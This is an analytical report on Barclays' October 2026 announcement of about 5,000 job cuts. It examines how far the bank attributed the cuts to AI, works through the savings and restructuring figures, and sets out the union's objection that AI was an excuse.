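# Barclays' description of AI as "icing on the cake" in its October 2026 job cuts

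## What Barclays announced on 22 October 2026

Barclays, one of Britain's four largest banks, employed about 93,000 people worldwide at the end of 2025. It is best known for its UK retail bank and its investment bank. On 22 October 2026, along with its results for July to September, Barclays announced that it would cut about 5,000 jobs during the year as it used AI and other technology to lower its costs. Its chief executive, CS Venkatakrishnan, told reporters the same day that AI was "the icing on the cake, not the cake". The announcement was mainly about costs, though most headlines tied the cuts to AI.

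### Size and timing

Anna Cross, the group finance director, put the reduction at "circa 5,000 full-time employees", a quote reported by the Guardian and repeated in Bot Mutiny's *Barclays Cuts 5,000 Jobs as Executives Cite AI Gains* (2026). She most likely meant full-time equivalents, the unit large employers usually use to count staff, in which two half-time posts count as one. If so, and if some of the posts are part-time, more than 5,000 people will be affected.

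The bank's presentation described the cuts as about 5% of the workforce, according to 杨 (2026), in *巴克莱银行第三季度利润总额73.7亿英镑，不及市场预估*, a report on the Chinese business site DoNews. The report also gives the figure of 93,000 staff. 5,000 is 5.4% of 93,000, but both numbers are approximate, so the difference is probably due to rounding.

About 1,000 of the jobs had gone in the first half of the year, and the remaining 4,000 or so were to go in the third and fourth quarters, according to *Barclays to axe 5,000 jobs in 2026 after banking on AI savings* (Norman, 2026), published in the London business paper City AM. The pace would therefore rise from roughly 170 jobs a month in the first half to roughly 670 a month in the second. Some of the 4,000 had presumably left by the day of the announcement, when the third quarter was over and ten weeks of the year remained, but the bank's reported remarks give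 no count for the third quarter alone.

Those remarks also leave open how Barclays will cut the jobs. It could reach "5,000 jobs" by dismissing people, not replacing those who leave, selling a business along with its staff, or some combination of these.

### Where the cuts fall

Venkatakrishnan said the cuts were spread across the bank but were "primarily related to operational and functional roles that service our business", Norman reported. Staff in these support functions, which include operations, technology and software development, serve the bank's business lines rather than its customers. Cross said support functions accounted for around 60% of the bank's "actions", a term that does not necessarily refer to jobs.

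Cross also reported that over the past year employees per branch had fallen by around 10% and call-centre volumes by 10%, according to Mawson (2026) in *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs*. These figures cannot be converted into job numbers, because Cross gave them as percentages and did not say how many of the 5,000 posts were in branches or call centres.

Where the cuts fell is much less certain. Williams (2026), in *Barclays fires 5,000 people after reporting record profits (£1.6 billion)*, wrote that they fell mainly on the UK retail bank and on back-office and administrative work, that they significantly affected the bank's operational offices in India, and that the investment bank lost some jobs. This is a second-hand account on a minor news site, and it puts the retail bank first, which Venkatakrishnan did not. Its headline also wrongly calls the profits a record.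 The £1.6bn is profit after tax, and Fortune (2024) reported nearly £1.6bn for the same quarter two years earlier. The executives' quoted remarks do not mention India. Back-office cuts there would be plausible for a large international bank, but they are unconfirmed, and no figure for India's share of the job cuts has emerged.

### What the programme saves and what it costs

Barclays expects more than £1.1bn of gross efficiency savings in 2027. Gross savings are the yearly costs that a programme removes, before accounting for cost increases over the same period from pay rises, general inflation and spending on new systems. A bank can therefore report large gross savings while its total costs barely change.

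Barclays expects total costs of about £18.5bn in 2026 and £18.4bn in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Barclays Expects Workforce Reduction of About 5,000 in Cost Drive* (2026). That is a fall of about half of one per cent. If the £1.1bn of savings comes off the 2026 total, other costs must rise by about £1bn to reach the 2027 figure. Much of the money saved is meant to be spent elsewhere. The News International's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as AI reshapes banking* (2026) quotes the bank's stated aim to "structurally reduce the cost base to generate capacity for investment".

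The savings are also too large to come from the 5,000 job cuts alone. Each cut would have to save £220,000 a year to account for the full £1.1bn. That is more than the bank's entire forecast costs for 2026, including buildings and computers as well as pay, which come to about £199,000 for each of its 93,000 staff. Some investment bankers do cost £220,000 a year, but operations staff and developers almost certainly cost less on average. A good part of the £1.1bn must therefore come from other sources, such as cheaper systems, less property or cuts made in earlier years, so the figure is a poor guide to how much the job cuts will save.

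Norman reported that Barclays had a goal of over £2bn in efficiency savings across 2026 to 2028. If the 2027 target uses the same measure, it would supply about half of that total. EconoTimes put the savings of the previous two years at about £700m in annual terms. If that is a yearly rate, Barclays plans to save over 50% more in 2027 than it had been saving each year.

The job cuts also bring a restructuring charge, which covers one-off costs such as severance pay. Most of the charge falls in the year when people leave, while the savings recur every year afterwards, so a bank that speeds up its job cuts has worse results at first and better results later. Barclays would spend about £600m on restructuring in 2026, roughly double its earlier estimate, according to 财联社's *巴克莱宣布裁员5000人，英国工会斥其以AI为借口抛弃员工* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial news agency.

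The agency took the £600m from unnamed media reports, but the figure fits what Barclays disclosed. The bank recorded £201m of what it calls "structural cost actions" in the third quarter and planned about £300m more in the fourth. That is about £500m for the second half, which leaves about £100m for the first. The first half would then account for a sixth of the spending and a fifth of the job cuts, which are close enough to make the £600m believable. The total works out at £120,000 for each of the 5,000 jobs, though severance per job is probably lower because restructuring charges often include other items, such as office closures.

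The £18.5bn in total costs for 2026 probably includes the £600m charge. If it does, and the charge for 2027 is smaller, the bank's ordinary running costs will be flat or slightly higher in 2027, even with 5,000 fewer jobs.

### The results and the earlier cost plans

Barclays announced the job cuts while its profits were rising. Profit before tax for the quarter was £2.322bn, up 12% on a year earlier, and income rose 3% to £7.4bn. Its cost-to-income ratio, the share of income spent on running the bank, improved from 63% to 62%. The bank also announced a £500m share buyback, a purchase of its own shares that passes cash to shareholders (Ingham, 2026, *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it rolls out AI*). The buyback was nearly as large as the restructuring charge for the whole year.

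Analysts had forecast a pre-tax profit of about £2.44bn, and the bank fell short by about £120m, or 5%. The shortfall came from the investment bank, where income from trading bonds, currencies and commodities fell 19% to £1.01bn, against a forecast of £1.28bn. Income from share trading was also £1.01bn, which beat the forecast of £842m but not by enough to make up the difference. Venkatakrishnan said "I am disappointed" about the bond-trading business, according to Business Standard's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs in AI-led cost drive* (2026), which cited a Reuters report. The shares fell that day, according to the German wire report dpa-AFX's *Barclays streicht nach Gewinnplus 5.000 Jobs* (2026).

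Barclays had a strong second quarter. Young (2026), in *Barclays profit up 31% to £3.3bn as TUC demands 35% bank surcharge*, reported a profit of £3.3bn and a higher income forecast. But spending earlier in the year had exceeded expectations, and investors complained about it at the half-year results even though the bank had launched a new round of cost-cutting in February, as 财联社 reported. Third-quarter costs were roughly as expected. The larger restructuring bill and the faster job cuts both came in the second half of the year, after those complaints. This timing suggests, but does not prove, that the bank was responding to its shareholders.

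The cost-cutting goes back to February 2024, when Venkatakrishnan presented an overhaul of the whole group, promising a "simpler, better and more balanced" bank. One aim was to depend less on the investment bank, whose income swings with the markets, but that has not worked so far. The investment bank brought in 44% of group revenue in 2025 and 48.4% in the first half of 2026, according to Norman (2026), in *Barclays set for investment bank boost as overhaul in focus*.

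The other aim was to cut £2bn of costs over the following years, and Barclays did better on this one. The investment research firm Edison Group noted that the bank reached its 2025 savings target of about £500m one quarter early, after a further £180m of gross savings in the third quarter. With its full-year results in February 2026, Barclays set new targets for the next three years. Venkatakrishnan told investors in Barclays' *BCS Q4 2025 Earnings Call* that these built on the improvements of the previous two years.

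Barclays therefore has two easily confused targets of about £2bn, one from its 2024 plan and one for 2026 to 2028. The 5,000 job cuts belong to the second target and are separate from the 5,000 jobs that Barclays cut in 2023.

### Progress since the announcement

There has been little news since on how the cuts are going. Unite, the trade union that objected to them, said it was in urgent talks with the bank. On 3 November, *Barclays and Natwest signal start of banking's AI job squeeze* (Norman, 2026) repeated the original timetable, with 1,000 jobs gone in the first half and the rest to go before the end of the year. It gave no newer count of departures.

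The same article reports that NatWest, another large British bank, had reduced its staff by 1,400 so far in 2026, including 1,000 in the latest quarter. Around a quarter of the reduction came from the sale of Mentor, a consultancy business, and the total excluded staff at Evelyn Partners, a wealth manager NatWest had taken over. Barclays' year-end staff count will need the same care, because the net change from 93,000 a year earlier will also reflect hiring and any businesses bought or sold. The net reduction could be more or less than 5,000 even if Barclays makes every cut it announced.

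## What the chief executive meant by icing and by cake

### The wording and the occasion

In the fullest version of the remark, which Mawson printed, Venkatakrishnan began the sentence by promising that Barclays would "employ AI at scale". By then calling AI the icing, he was ranking it against something else. He can hardly have meant that it was unimportant to the bank, since he had just promised to use a lot of it.

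He probably made the remark twice on 22 October. *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026), a Newsweek article, links the words "AI at scale" to the speech that Barclays published for its results call with analysts and investors. But Norman's City AM article, last updated at 8:46 that morning, already included the icing phrase. The previous year's call started at 4:30 am in New York, or 9:30 am in London, according to finanzen.at's *Barclays (BCS) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). If Barclays kept to that hour, Norman had the phrase at least 44 minutes before the call. He could have taken it from an advance copy of the speech, but the briefing for reporters is the more likely source, because his article also quotes Venkatakrishnan speaking loosely, as if answering a question.

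If the line was in the speech, Barclays chose it in advance and with investors in mind. They had complained about costs in the summer and would want to hear that the savings were real and that AI could bring more. It would then be reasonable to read the words closely, which would be unfair if someone had improvised them under questioning.

### The "bulk of the efficiency gains"

Reporters asked Venkatakrishnan how many of the job cuts were directly linked to advances in AI, but he did not give a number. According to Bot Mutiny, which retells the Guardian's report, he pointed to the bank's "deep investments" in technology and its work on simpler processes. He said this was "driving the bulk of the efficiency gains" so far. He also said AI had "an important role to play" and might have a more important one in future.

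Twelve days later, on 3 November, Norman reported the same answer differently, writing that Venkatakrishnan said AI was driving the "bulk of efficiency gains". The two accounts cannot both be right, because "bulk" means more than half. In the Guardian's version, technology investment and simpler processes produced more than half of the gains, leaving less than half for AI and everything else, whereas in City AM's version AI alone produced more than half.

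The Guardian's version is almost certainly correct. The two accounts don't conflict in the words they quote. Norman quotes only "bulk of efficiency gains", and the claim that AI was driving them is his paraphrase. The mistake seems to be about what "that" referred to. In the longer quotation it refers to the investments and the simpler processes, and AI comes up only in the next sentence. Shortening the passage while keeping AI as its subject attributes the gains to the wrong cause.

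Other reports of the same day support this. Cameron also quotes Venkatakrishnan on "deep investments", and adds that they went into "modernizing" and "harmonizing our systems". Chowdhury (2026), in *Indian American banker CS Venkatakrishnan leads Barclays’ AI push*, wrote that Venkatakrishnan attributed the efficiency gains to several years of investment in technology. On 22 October, Norman also quoted him calling the job cuts "a result of the investments which we've made in technology".

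The November version also makes little sense next to the icing remark, which Norman quoted immediately afterwards, because AI would be the cake if it were behind most of the gains. The error affects the rest of that article too, because Norman used the quote as evidence that Venkatakrishnan had changed his tone on AI since May.

Even the correct version leaves much about AI's role in the job cuts unclear. Venkatakrishnan was asked about jobs but answered about efficiency gains, only some of which come from cutting jobs, and he covered only the gains "so far". He could have given the same answer while believing that AI had played a minor part in the first 1,000 cuts and would play a larger part in the next 4,000.

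It is also unclear from his reported remarks what he counted as AI. Banks have for decades detected card fraud with machine learning, in which a program picks up patterns from past data. If some of the "deep investments" went into such systems, the technology category already includes some AI. He more likely meant the newer systems that write text and computer code, since he spoke of AI as something whose role might still grow.

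### What the cake is made of

Mawson reported that Venkatakrishnan placed AI within a broader overhaul of the bank's technology. The cake is the standardised data, modernised infrastructure and simpler processes that make up this overhaul. Data are standardised when every system in the bank records the same fact in the same way. Infrastructure means the computers and software that hold the accounts and move the money, and it is modern, roughly, when other programs can look things up in it and give it instructions at any time. A process is simpler when it has fewer steps, fewer transfers between departments and fewer special cases.

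Large banks tend to lack all three. They have grown by buying other banks and have added products over decades, often with a separate computer system for each. Some of the oldest systems update their records only once a day, overnight.

Suppose a customer dies, leaving a current account, a credit card and a mortgage with the same bank, and her son reports the death. (This is an illustration, and not a description of how Barclays works.) The bank has to do roughly the following:

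1. It has to find everything she held. If the card system has her at an old address and the mortgage system has her under a former surname, an employee must search each system and judge whether the records belong to the same person. With standardised data, one search finds all three products.
2. It has to freeze the accounts and stop the charges. If the three systems cannot exchange instructions, an employee types the change into each one. With modern infrastructure, a single instruction reaches all of them.
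3. It has to check documents and approve payments. If the mortgage department insists on its own copy of the death certificate and its own approval, the son and the staff do the work twice. A simpler process has one check, which every department accepts.
4. It has to read the certificate and the will, answer the son's questions, and notice anything unusual, such as a dispute between relatives. Ordinary software is bad at this because the documents and questions vary so much. AI is good at it.

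If the bank brings in AI without fixing the first three steps, the AI will read the certificate in seconds, and then an employee will spend an hour searching, typing and chasing approvals. The bank saves a few minutes per case and can cut hardly any jobs. If it fixes those steps, AI can handle a simple case almost from beginning to end, and staff are left with the difficult ones.

The first three steps also save a lot of work without any AI, because one search replaces three and one instruction replaces three rounds of typing. A bank could therefore get most of its savings from the overhaul, as Venkatakrishnan said Barclays had, before it used much AI.

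The argument has limits, because AI can match untidy records and operate an old system through the same screens that employees use. It is slower and riskier that way, and a bank that freezes the wrong person's account has to answer for the mistake. Some uses of AI barely depend on the overhaul. A tool that helps developers write software needs access to the bank's code but not tidy customer records. Developers are also the one group whose smaller numbers Anna Cross, the finance director, explicitly linked to AI.

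Developers also carry out the overhaul. If AI helps them replace old systems faster, some of the gains that Venkatakrishnan attributed to technology investment came partly from AI. Barclays probably could not measure how much.

### A small share or the last layer

The remark could mean that AI accounts for only a small share of the gains. It could also mean that AI is the last layer the bank adds and works only on top of the others.

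In everyday English "the icing on the cake" is a pleasant extra on top of something already good. That meaning and the answer about the bulk of the gains both favour the reading about size, but neither shows that AI's share is tiny. A share of 5% or 40% would fall short of the bulk, though "an important role" would be an odd description of 5%. His words support an estimate of less than half, but nothing more exact.

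His other comments around the remark better support the reading about order. Chowdhury reported that he stressed AI could not deliver its full benefits without the technology underneath it, and quoted him on where Barclays was using it: "Where the infrastructure is modern, we've been applying it here". This reading also explains why a promise to use AI "at scale" could appear in the same sentence as the icing remark, since the bank would spread AI more widely as it finished the rest. Barclays was still testing some of its AI at the time. It is one of eight firms in the second group of a programme in which the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, helps companies test AI applications. Ingham reported that the tests began in April and would finish by the end of the year.

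Still, the word "only" is stronger than what he said. He said where Barclays had been applying AI and that AI needed modern systems to bring its full benefits. He didn't rule out some benefit elsewhere.

Both readings can be true, and the one about order helps to explain the one about size. If Barclays has mostly put AI where its systems are modern, and only part of the bank has modern systems, then AI's share of the gains so far will be limited. If AI is simply a minor tool, its share will stay small after the overhaul is finished, but if the unfinished overhaul has been holding it back, the share should rise. Venkatakrishnan leaned towards the second possibility, but said only that AI's role "may" grow.

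There is a complication when AI depends on other technology, which is that the shares stop adding up. Suppose 100 people handle the accounts of customers who have died. The overhaul alone would let the bank manage with 70 of them. AI alone, on the old systems, would save no jobs. With both, the bank needs only 50. The numbers are invented, but they show how the accounting works:

| What the bank introduces | Staff needed | Jobs cut |
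|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 |
| AI only | 100 | 0 |
| The overhaul only | 70 | 30 |
| Both | 50 | 50 |

The overhaul alone would have removed 30 of the 50 jobs, so a chief executive could truthfully say that it drove most of the gains. But the other 20 jobs, a large share at 40%, are AI-caused cuts, meaning jobs that the bank would not have cut at that time without AI. The overhaul was necessary for all 50 cuts and AI for 20 of them. These shares add up to 140% because those 20 cuts needed both.

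Everything Venkatakrishnan said about the cake could be true even if a substantial number of people lost their jobs because of AI. The true figure at Barclays could just as well be far below 40%. The metaphor is compatible with both possibilities, so turning it into a percentage would be a mistake.

Cameron also suggests that Barclays modernised and harmonised its systems in order to integrate AI more fully. In that case, AI was arguably the reason for the whole programme, both cake and icing. But Cameron makes this link to AI in his own words, and it does not appear in the words he quotes. The plan to make Barclays "simpler" dates from February 2024, and banks had been replacing old systems for many years before that because they are expensive to run and prone to failure. The prospect of using AI probably made the work more attractive, but it is unlikely to have been the main reason for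 starting.

### What he said before October

AI was already part of the cost plan that Barclays presented in February 2026. AI News' *Barclays bets on AI to cut costs and boost returns* described AI as part of the bank's ongoing cost management but "not the only factor", and mentioned better market conditions and growth in the United States as other factors. This description is the news site's, not a quotation from Venkatakrishnan, and it gives AI a smaller role than the headline does.

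In April Vim Maru, who runs Barclays UK, also played down the threat to jobs. He said the bank was using AI to streamline internal processes, Ingham reported, but he was cautious about its effect on the workforce. He compared AI to cash machines, saying that when they arrived, bank staff moved to other work and did not lose their jobs. By October the bank was describing a programme of 5,000 cuts. The comparison could still hold for some of the staff involved, since Barclays has not disclosed how many of them will move to other roles.

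Venkatakrishnan made his clearest statement in May. According to Norman, he said that the "fundamental impact" of AI was coming but that he did not quite see it "yet". This account deserves some caution because little of it is direct quotation and the same article misreported the answer about efficiency gains. Norman contrasted the statement with the October remarks as evidence that the tone had "switched" by the autumn.

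With the October answer corrected, most of that contrast disappears. In May, Venkatakrishnan thought that the large effects of AI were still to come. In October, he thought that other technology had produced most of the gains so far and that AI might matter more later. These views are compatible, but his emphasis did change. He went from saying "not yet" to giving AI "an important role" and promising to use it "at scale". This is about what one would expect if he had watched the tools improve for five months without changing his mind about how a bank has to introduce them.

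Barclays planned four times as many job cuts in the second half of the year as in the first, while the chief executive's opinions about AI changed far less. He said that he could not yet see AI's fundamental impact during the first half, so by his own account the bank could cut jobs at that period's rate without that impact. His remarks about AI do not explain the increase.

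## How much of the reduction Barclays attributed to AI

Barclays did not say how many of the 5,000 job cuts were due to AI. When reporters asked for a figure on 22 October 2026, the chief executive answered with a remark about efficiency gains. Bot Mutiny noted that the Guardian's account of the exchange had no figure, and neither do the other press reports of the bank's calls that day. The bank might have given analysts a figure that no journalist printed, but that is unlikely, since reporters wanted that number.

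Anna Cross, the finance director, explicitly tied AI to only one group of staff, the developers, and didn't say how many of them would go. According to Cameron, when Newsweek asked the bank for comment, a spokesperson talked about "building the workforce and skills needed to deliver our strategy", which doesn't give a reason for the cuts.

The bank therefore attributed some of the cuts to AI, but evidently not all of them. Carsten Maple, a professor of cyber systems engineering at the University of Warwick, told Newsweek that it would be wrong to attribute all 5,000 to AI, because the bank was also cutting costs and modernising its technology more widely. He also thought the announcement showed that investment in AI was starting to influence banks' decisions about jobs. Both points are reasonable, but AI could still account for anywhere from a few of the cuts to nearly all of them.

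### Attributed cuts and AI-caused cuts

An employer attributes a job cut to AI by stating that AI is a cause of it. Whether AI really caused the cut is a separate question, and the answer is a subtraction:

*AI-caused cuts = jobs cut − jobs the employer would have cut by the same date without AI*

Barclays' cuts total about 5,000 jobs. Nobody outside the bank knows how many of those jobs would have gone without AI, and the bank may not know either, because it would have to work out what its managers would have done without it. AI caused 500 of the cuts if 4,500 would have happened anyway, and 2,000 if 3,000 would have.

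A cut can be attributed to AI without AI having caused it. For example, the bank might have already decided to shrink a software team's budget when the team's manager attributes the smaller team to its new coding tools. AI could also cause cuts that the bank attributes only to "technology", such as when customers start getting answers from an AI chatbot and the bank needs fewer people on the phones.

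Under the definition, a cut can also be AI-caused even if no AI has taken over the work. Barclays wants its savings to pay for investment, and some of that money will presumably go to AI. If the bank cuts a post to pay for AI, and would otherwise have kept that post, the cut is AI-caused. So is a cut that the bank makes early because it expects AI to do the work next year.

The number of cuts caused by AI also depends on when the count ends. If AI lets the bank remove a post in 2026 that it would have removed in 2028 anyway, the cut is AI-caused if the count stops at the end of 2026, but not if it runs to the end of 2028.

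### The causes Barclays named

Cross's remark about developers is the bank's clearest attribution to AI. According to Mawson's article, she said the cuts in support functions included "fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive". The Guardian's version has a comma after "developers", so the AI clause could be read as explaining all the cuts in support functions. But listeners can't reliably hear a comma, and Mawson's article links to the speech that Barclays published, so her version is probably closer to the bank's own text. EconoTimes also understood Cross to link AI to the developer roles in particular.

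If each developer gets 10% more done, Barclays can do the same work with about 9% fewer developers, or keep everyone and do 10% more. The bank had plenty of work for them because it was still replacing old systems, so its decision to cut at least some of the posts reflects its cost targets as well as its new tools. AI probably still caused most of these cuts, because cutting the posts without the tools would have meant giving up some of the work. But some developers would have left anyway as their projects ended.

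The call centres are harder to classify. Mawson reported Cross as saying that better customer-facing technology had reduced call volumes by 10% over the past year, and that better technology inside the call centres had made staff more productive. The customer-facing technology could be an app that lets people unfreeze a card, which needs no AI, or a chatbot, which now usually uses it. The call-centre tools could be AI that summarises each conversation or a screen that shows all of a customer's accounts at once. "Other technology" is the safest category because Cross named AI when discussing the developers but not the call centres, though some of the call-centre technology may well be AI.

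A 10% fall in calls also doesn't necessarily mean 10% fewer call-centre staff. Technology tends to remove the easy calls, so the remaining ones take longer on average, and the bank could have cut staff by less than 10%. Greater productivity could have made the cut larger.

Employees per branch fell by around 10%, which Mawson attributed to "changes to branch staffing". That explanation nearly restates the fact and doesn't mention technology. The fall looks like ordinary cost-cutting, though the bank can run a branch with fewer people partly because so many customers now use the app. The change in total branch staff also depends on how many branches Barclays opened or closed that year. The total would have stayed about the same if the bank had added 11% more branches, and fallen by more than 10% if it had closed some.

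Both 10% figures cover the past year, probably the twelve months to September 2026. About a quarter of that period falls in 2025, before the programme of 5,000 cuts began. The figures show what sort of savings Barclays had been making, but not how the 5,000 cuts break down.

The last cause is simplification of the organisation, such as merging teams that do similar work or removing a layer of managers. Cross, the finance director, told analysts that the restructuring in the third and fourth quarters was sizeable and reflected both a simpler organisation and the effects of AI, according to 财联社. The report is in Chinese, so her exact English words could differ, and it does not include a split between the two causes. Barclays planned to make 4,000 of the cuts in those two quarters, and Cross evidently thought that AI was one reason for them, which goes further than the remark about developers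 alone.

The News International gave the same two causes but described the second as "AI-driven technological efficiencies". That wording merges AI with the rest of the bank's technology, which the chief executive had taken care to separate. Ingham also grouped them, crediting "artificial intelligence and other technology", so neither phrase shows how much of the reduction was due to AI alone.

| What Cross described | Best category | What is unclear |
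|---|---|---|
| Fewer developers | AI | How many, and how many would have left anyway |
| 10% fewer calls | Other technology | Whether customers were using AI chatbots |
| More productive call-centre staff | Other technology | Whether the new tools included AI |
| About 10% fewer staff per branch | Cost-cutting | How far the app made it possible |
| A simpler organisation | Cost-cutting | Whether AI had taken over some of the work |

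One row of the table is about AI alone, and AI could have played a part in each of the others. The number of rows doesn't indicate the number of jobs, since the developers could be the largest or smallest group in the table.

### The 60% figure

Cross said that "around 60% of the group actions" related to support functions. That figure is easy to mistake for AI's share of the cuts, because it is the only large percentage in her account of them and she mentioned AI in the same sentence.

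Cameron came closest to making that mistake. He wrote that 60% of the cuts would concern support functions, "meaning" fewer developers as AI made people more productive. This wording implies that developers make up the whole 60%, so AI appears to account for all of those job losses. Cross had said "including", which makes developers one group among several. Support functions also include operations staff and other office workers whom Cross did not connect with AI.

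A smaller and more common error was to apply the 60% figure to jobs instead of "actions". *Barclays cuts 5,000 jobs as it leans on AI to lower costs* (2026), in the personnel managers' trade publication Human Resources Director, puts 60% of "the roles affected" in support functions, and 财联社 also applied the percentage to jobs. EconoTimes got this right and warned that 60% was not a stated share of the workforce reduction.

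If actions did match jobs, 60% would be 3,000 posts, with the other 2,000 in branches, call centres and the business lines. But Barclays uses the term "structural cost actions" for restructuring measures that it counts in pounds, so the 60% may well be a share of spending. In that case the number of posts depends on how much it costs to remove each one:

| Average cost of removing a support post, compared with other posts | Support posts among the 5,000 |
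|---|---|
| Half as much | 3,750 |
| The same | 3,000 |
| Half as much again | 2,500 |

The first row is more plausible than the last, because severance pay usually rises with salary and the other posts include investment bankers. The calculation assumes that all the money goes on removing posts, but some of it may go on closing offices.

Whichever row is right, the percentage measures where the cuts fell, not how many were due to AI. A bank could cut only support posts without using any AI, by moving the work to a cheaper city or doing less of it, or cut only branch posts because of AI. Estimating AI's share from the 60% would require knowing what share of the support posts belonged to developers and other staff whose work AI had reduced, and Barclays has not published those figures.

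Some coverage blamed AI for the cuts without giving a percentage. *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs while handing work over to AI* (Collins, 2026), an article on the technology site TechRadar, had the summary line "AI to blame for even more job cuts in 2026", although its full headline also quoted the "icing on the cake" remark.

### What the savings imply

The savings target isn't enough to work out AI's share of the reduction, but it does show how little the chief executive's answer about efficiency gains rules out.

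The reports do not make entirely clear what the £1.1bn of gross savings expected in 2027 covers. Mawson attributed it to the restructuring programme that includes the job cuts. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian described the job cuts as "part of" plans to save that amount, so the plans may also include measures unrelated to jobs. The Guardian's description fits the figures better, because £1.1bn is £220,000 for each of the 5,000 jobs, too much to come from the job cuts alone.

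The figure per job would be even higher if the £1.1bn counts only savings that are new in 2027. A job cut at the end of March 2026 saved nine months of pay that year, so it adds only three months of new savings in 2027. If Barclays spread its cuts evenly within each half of the year, the 5,000 jobs would produce about 3,250 job-years of new savings in 2027. Each job-year would then have to save almost £340,000, which is more than any plausible mix of developers, operations staff and branch employees costs.

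The average cost of the jobs that Barclays is cutting is not public. It is probably well below £199,000, the bank's total costs per employee, and it would be lower still if many of the posts are in India. The table shows how much of the £1.1bn the job cuts would supply at several assumed costs per job, including pension contributions and payroll taxes:

| Assumed yearly cost of a job | Saved by 5,000 cuts | Share of £1.1bn |
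|---|---|---|
| £50,000 | £250m | 23% |
| £80,000 | £400m | 36% |
| £110,000 | £550m | 50% |
| £199,000 | £995m | 90% |

At £80,000 a job, nearly two-thirds of the savings must come from elsewhere.

Venkatakrishnan's answer that technology investment and simpler processes had driven "the bulk of the efficiency gains" does not necessarily limit AI to a minority of the job cuts, though it sounds as if it does. If job cuts supply only 36% of the savings, AI could be behind all of them and the bulk of the savings would still come from something else. The table can't be applied directly to his answer, because he was talking about the gains so far and the £1.1bn is a forecast. Even so, a minority share of the savings is compatible with any share of the job cuts.

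Judging by the other causes the bank named, AI did not cause all 5,000 cuts. This inference is based on Cross's account of branches and simplification, not on the answer about the bulk of the gains.

### The 2023 cuts as a baseline

Barclays also cut 5,000 jobs in 2023, also mostly in support functions, and cited fewer layers of management and more automation. By the end of that year, AI tools that write text and code had been widely available for only about a year, and large banks were mostly still testing them. "Automation" would therefore mostly have meant software that follows fixed rules, perhaps with some older machine learning.

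Barclays had also given a similar reason for cutting costs before. In October 2023 it was "evaluating material structural cost actions" to improve its returns and warned that the charges could be large, according to Cyprus Mail's *Barclays signals major cost cuts as margin pressure mounts* (2023). The bank again used the term "structural cost actions" for its restructuring spending in 2026.

Barclays had already made a reduction of this size and type without today's AI, cutting 5,000 jobs in a year, largely in the same parts of the bank. It is therefore plausible that a large part of the 2026 cuts would have happened anyway.

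The matching figures of 5,000 for 2023 and 2026 don't show that AI caused no cuts in 2026. The baseline in the definition is what Barclays would have done in 2026 without AI, which may differ from what it did in 2023. A bank can remove a layer of management only once, and the easiest posts to automate go first, so each round of cuts should be harder to find than the last. If Barclays had already made its easy cuts, it may have needed AI to reach 5,000 again. On the other hand, it had spent three more years modernising its systems, which would have made some new cuts possible without AI. There are no figures for either effect.

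The first half of 2026 could serve as a baseline instead. Barclays cut about 1,000 jobs in those six months, when the chief executive said that he could not yet see AI's fundamental impact. At that rate it would have cut 2,000 over the full year, which leaves 3,000 extra cuts in the second half that one might be tempted to credit to AI. (That this equals 60% of 5,000 is a coincidence.)

But on its second-quarter results call, Barclays (2026) gave investors a different reason for further cost actions in the second half. It said it would use "some of the capacity from our stronger first-half profitability" to take them. A bank that is ahead of its profit target can absorb restructuring charges more easily. Barclays added that the actions would give it more flexibility over costs from 2027 and more confidence in its 2028 target for return on tangible equity, a measure of profit against shareholders'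 capital.

This explains why Barclays sped up when it did, without reference to AI. It also makes it less likely that investors' complaints about the half-year results set off the faster cuts, since the bank announced its plan for further actions along with those results. The complaints may still have made the cuts larger. Good profits can't explain which posts the bank could do without, but by Cross's account AI partly does.

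### A hypothetical split of the 5,000

The next table shows how much the answer depends on the definition when the facts stay the same. All its numbers are invented except the total of 5,000 and the 3,000 support posts, a figure that holds if Cross's 60% is a share of jobs.

| Group | Jobs cut | Jobs the bank would have cut in 2026 without AI | AI-caused cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 600 | 200 | 400 |
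| Support posts that new systems and simpler processes removed | 1,800 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Support posts that needed both new systems and AI | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Call centres | 700 | 500 | 200 |
| Branches | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Other posts | 700 | 700 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5,000** | **3,800** | **1,200** |

Suppose that the bank, as in October, links only the developer cuts to AI. It then attributes 600 cuts to AI, or 12% of the total, when AI caused 1,200, or 24%, so it understates AI's effect by half. The 600 include 200 developers who would have gone anyway, but they leave out 800 cuts that AI caused in support functions and call centres, which the bank described as the result of technology or simplification.

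Counting every post in a group where AI played any part (the developers, the support posts that needed AI and the call centres) gives 1,900, or 38% of the total. Misreading the 60% figure gives 3,000, and a headline attributing the whole programme to AI implies 5,000.

Measuring over a longer period lowers the number of cuts attributable to AI. If Barclays would have removed 500 of the 1,200 posts by the end of 2028 even without AI, because it would have finished modernising the systems behind them, AI only brought those cuts forward. It would then have caused 700 cuts over the three years of the cost plan, or 14% of the reduction. The other 500 people would still have lost up to almost three years of work at the bank because of AI.

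## Whether AI was an excuse for the cuts

Sharon Graham, the general secretary of Unite, one of Britain's largest trade unions, said on the day of the announcement that Barclays was "using AI as an excuse to discard its loyal and long-suffering workforce". The Scottish technology news site DIGIT quoted her in *Barclays to Cut 5,000 Jobs Amid AI Expansion* (2026). If she meant that Barclays passed off ordinary cost-cutting as the work of AI, the evidence is mostly against her. She has a better case for the narrower complaint that the bank named AI as a reason without ever saying how many of the cuts were due to it.

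### Unite's demand and the bank's reply

Graham wanted employers to improve their workers' skills "so that they remain employed as new technology changes the workplace", Cameron reported. Graham called the bank's approach "short-term" and "kneejerk", but said Unite accepted the need for new technology as long as people did not lose good, skilled jobs to it. According to 财联社, Unite described its talks with the bank as urgent and frank, which usually means that the two sides disagree.

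When Newsweek asked Barclays about the criticism, the bank replied that it had made several investments of this kind, including £150m "in our colleagues' future skills by 2030". That is about £1,600 for each of its 93,000 employees, or £400 a year if Barclays spreads it over four years. The bank expected to spend about four times the £150m on restructuring in 2026 alone. The timing weakens the reply more than the amount does, because Barclays planned to finish the cuts by the end of December 2026, so most of the people who benefit from training up to 2030 will be those who kept their jobs.

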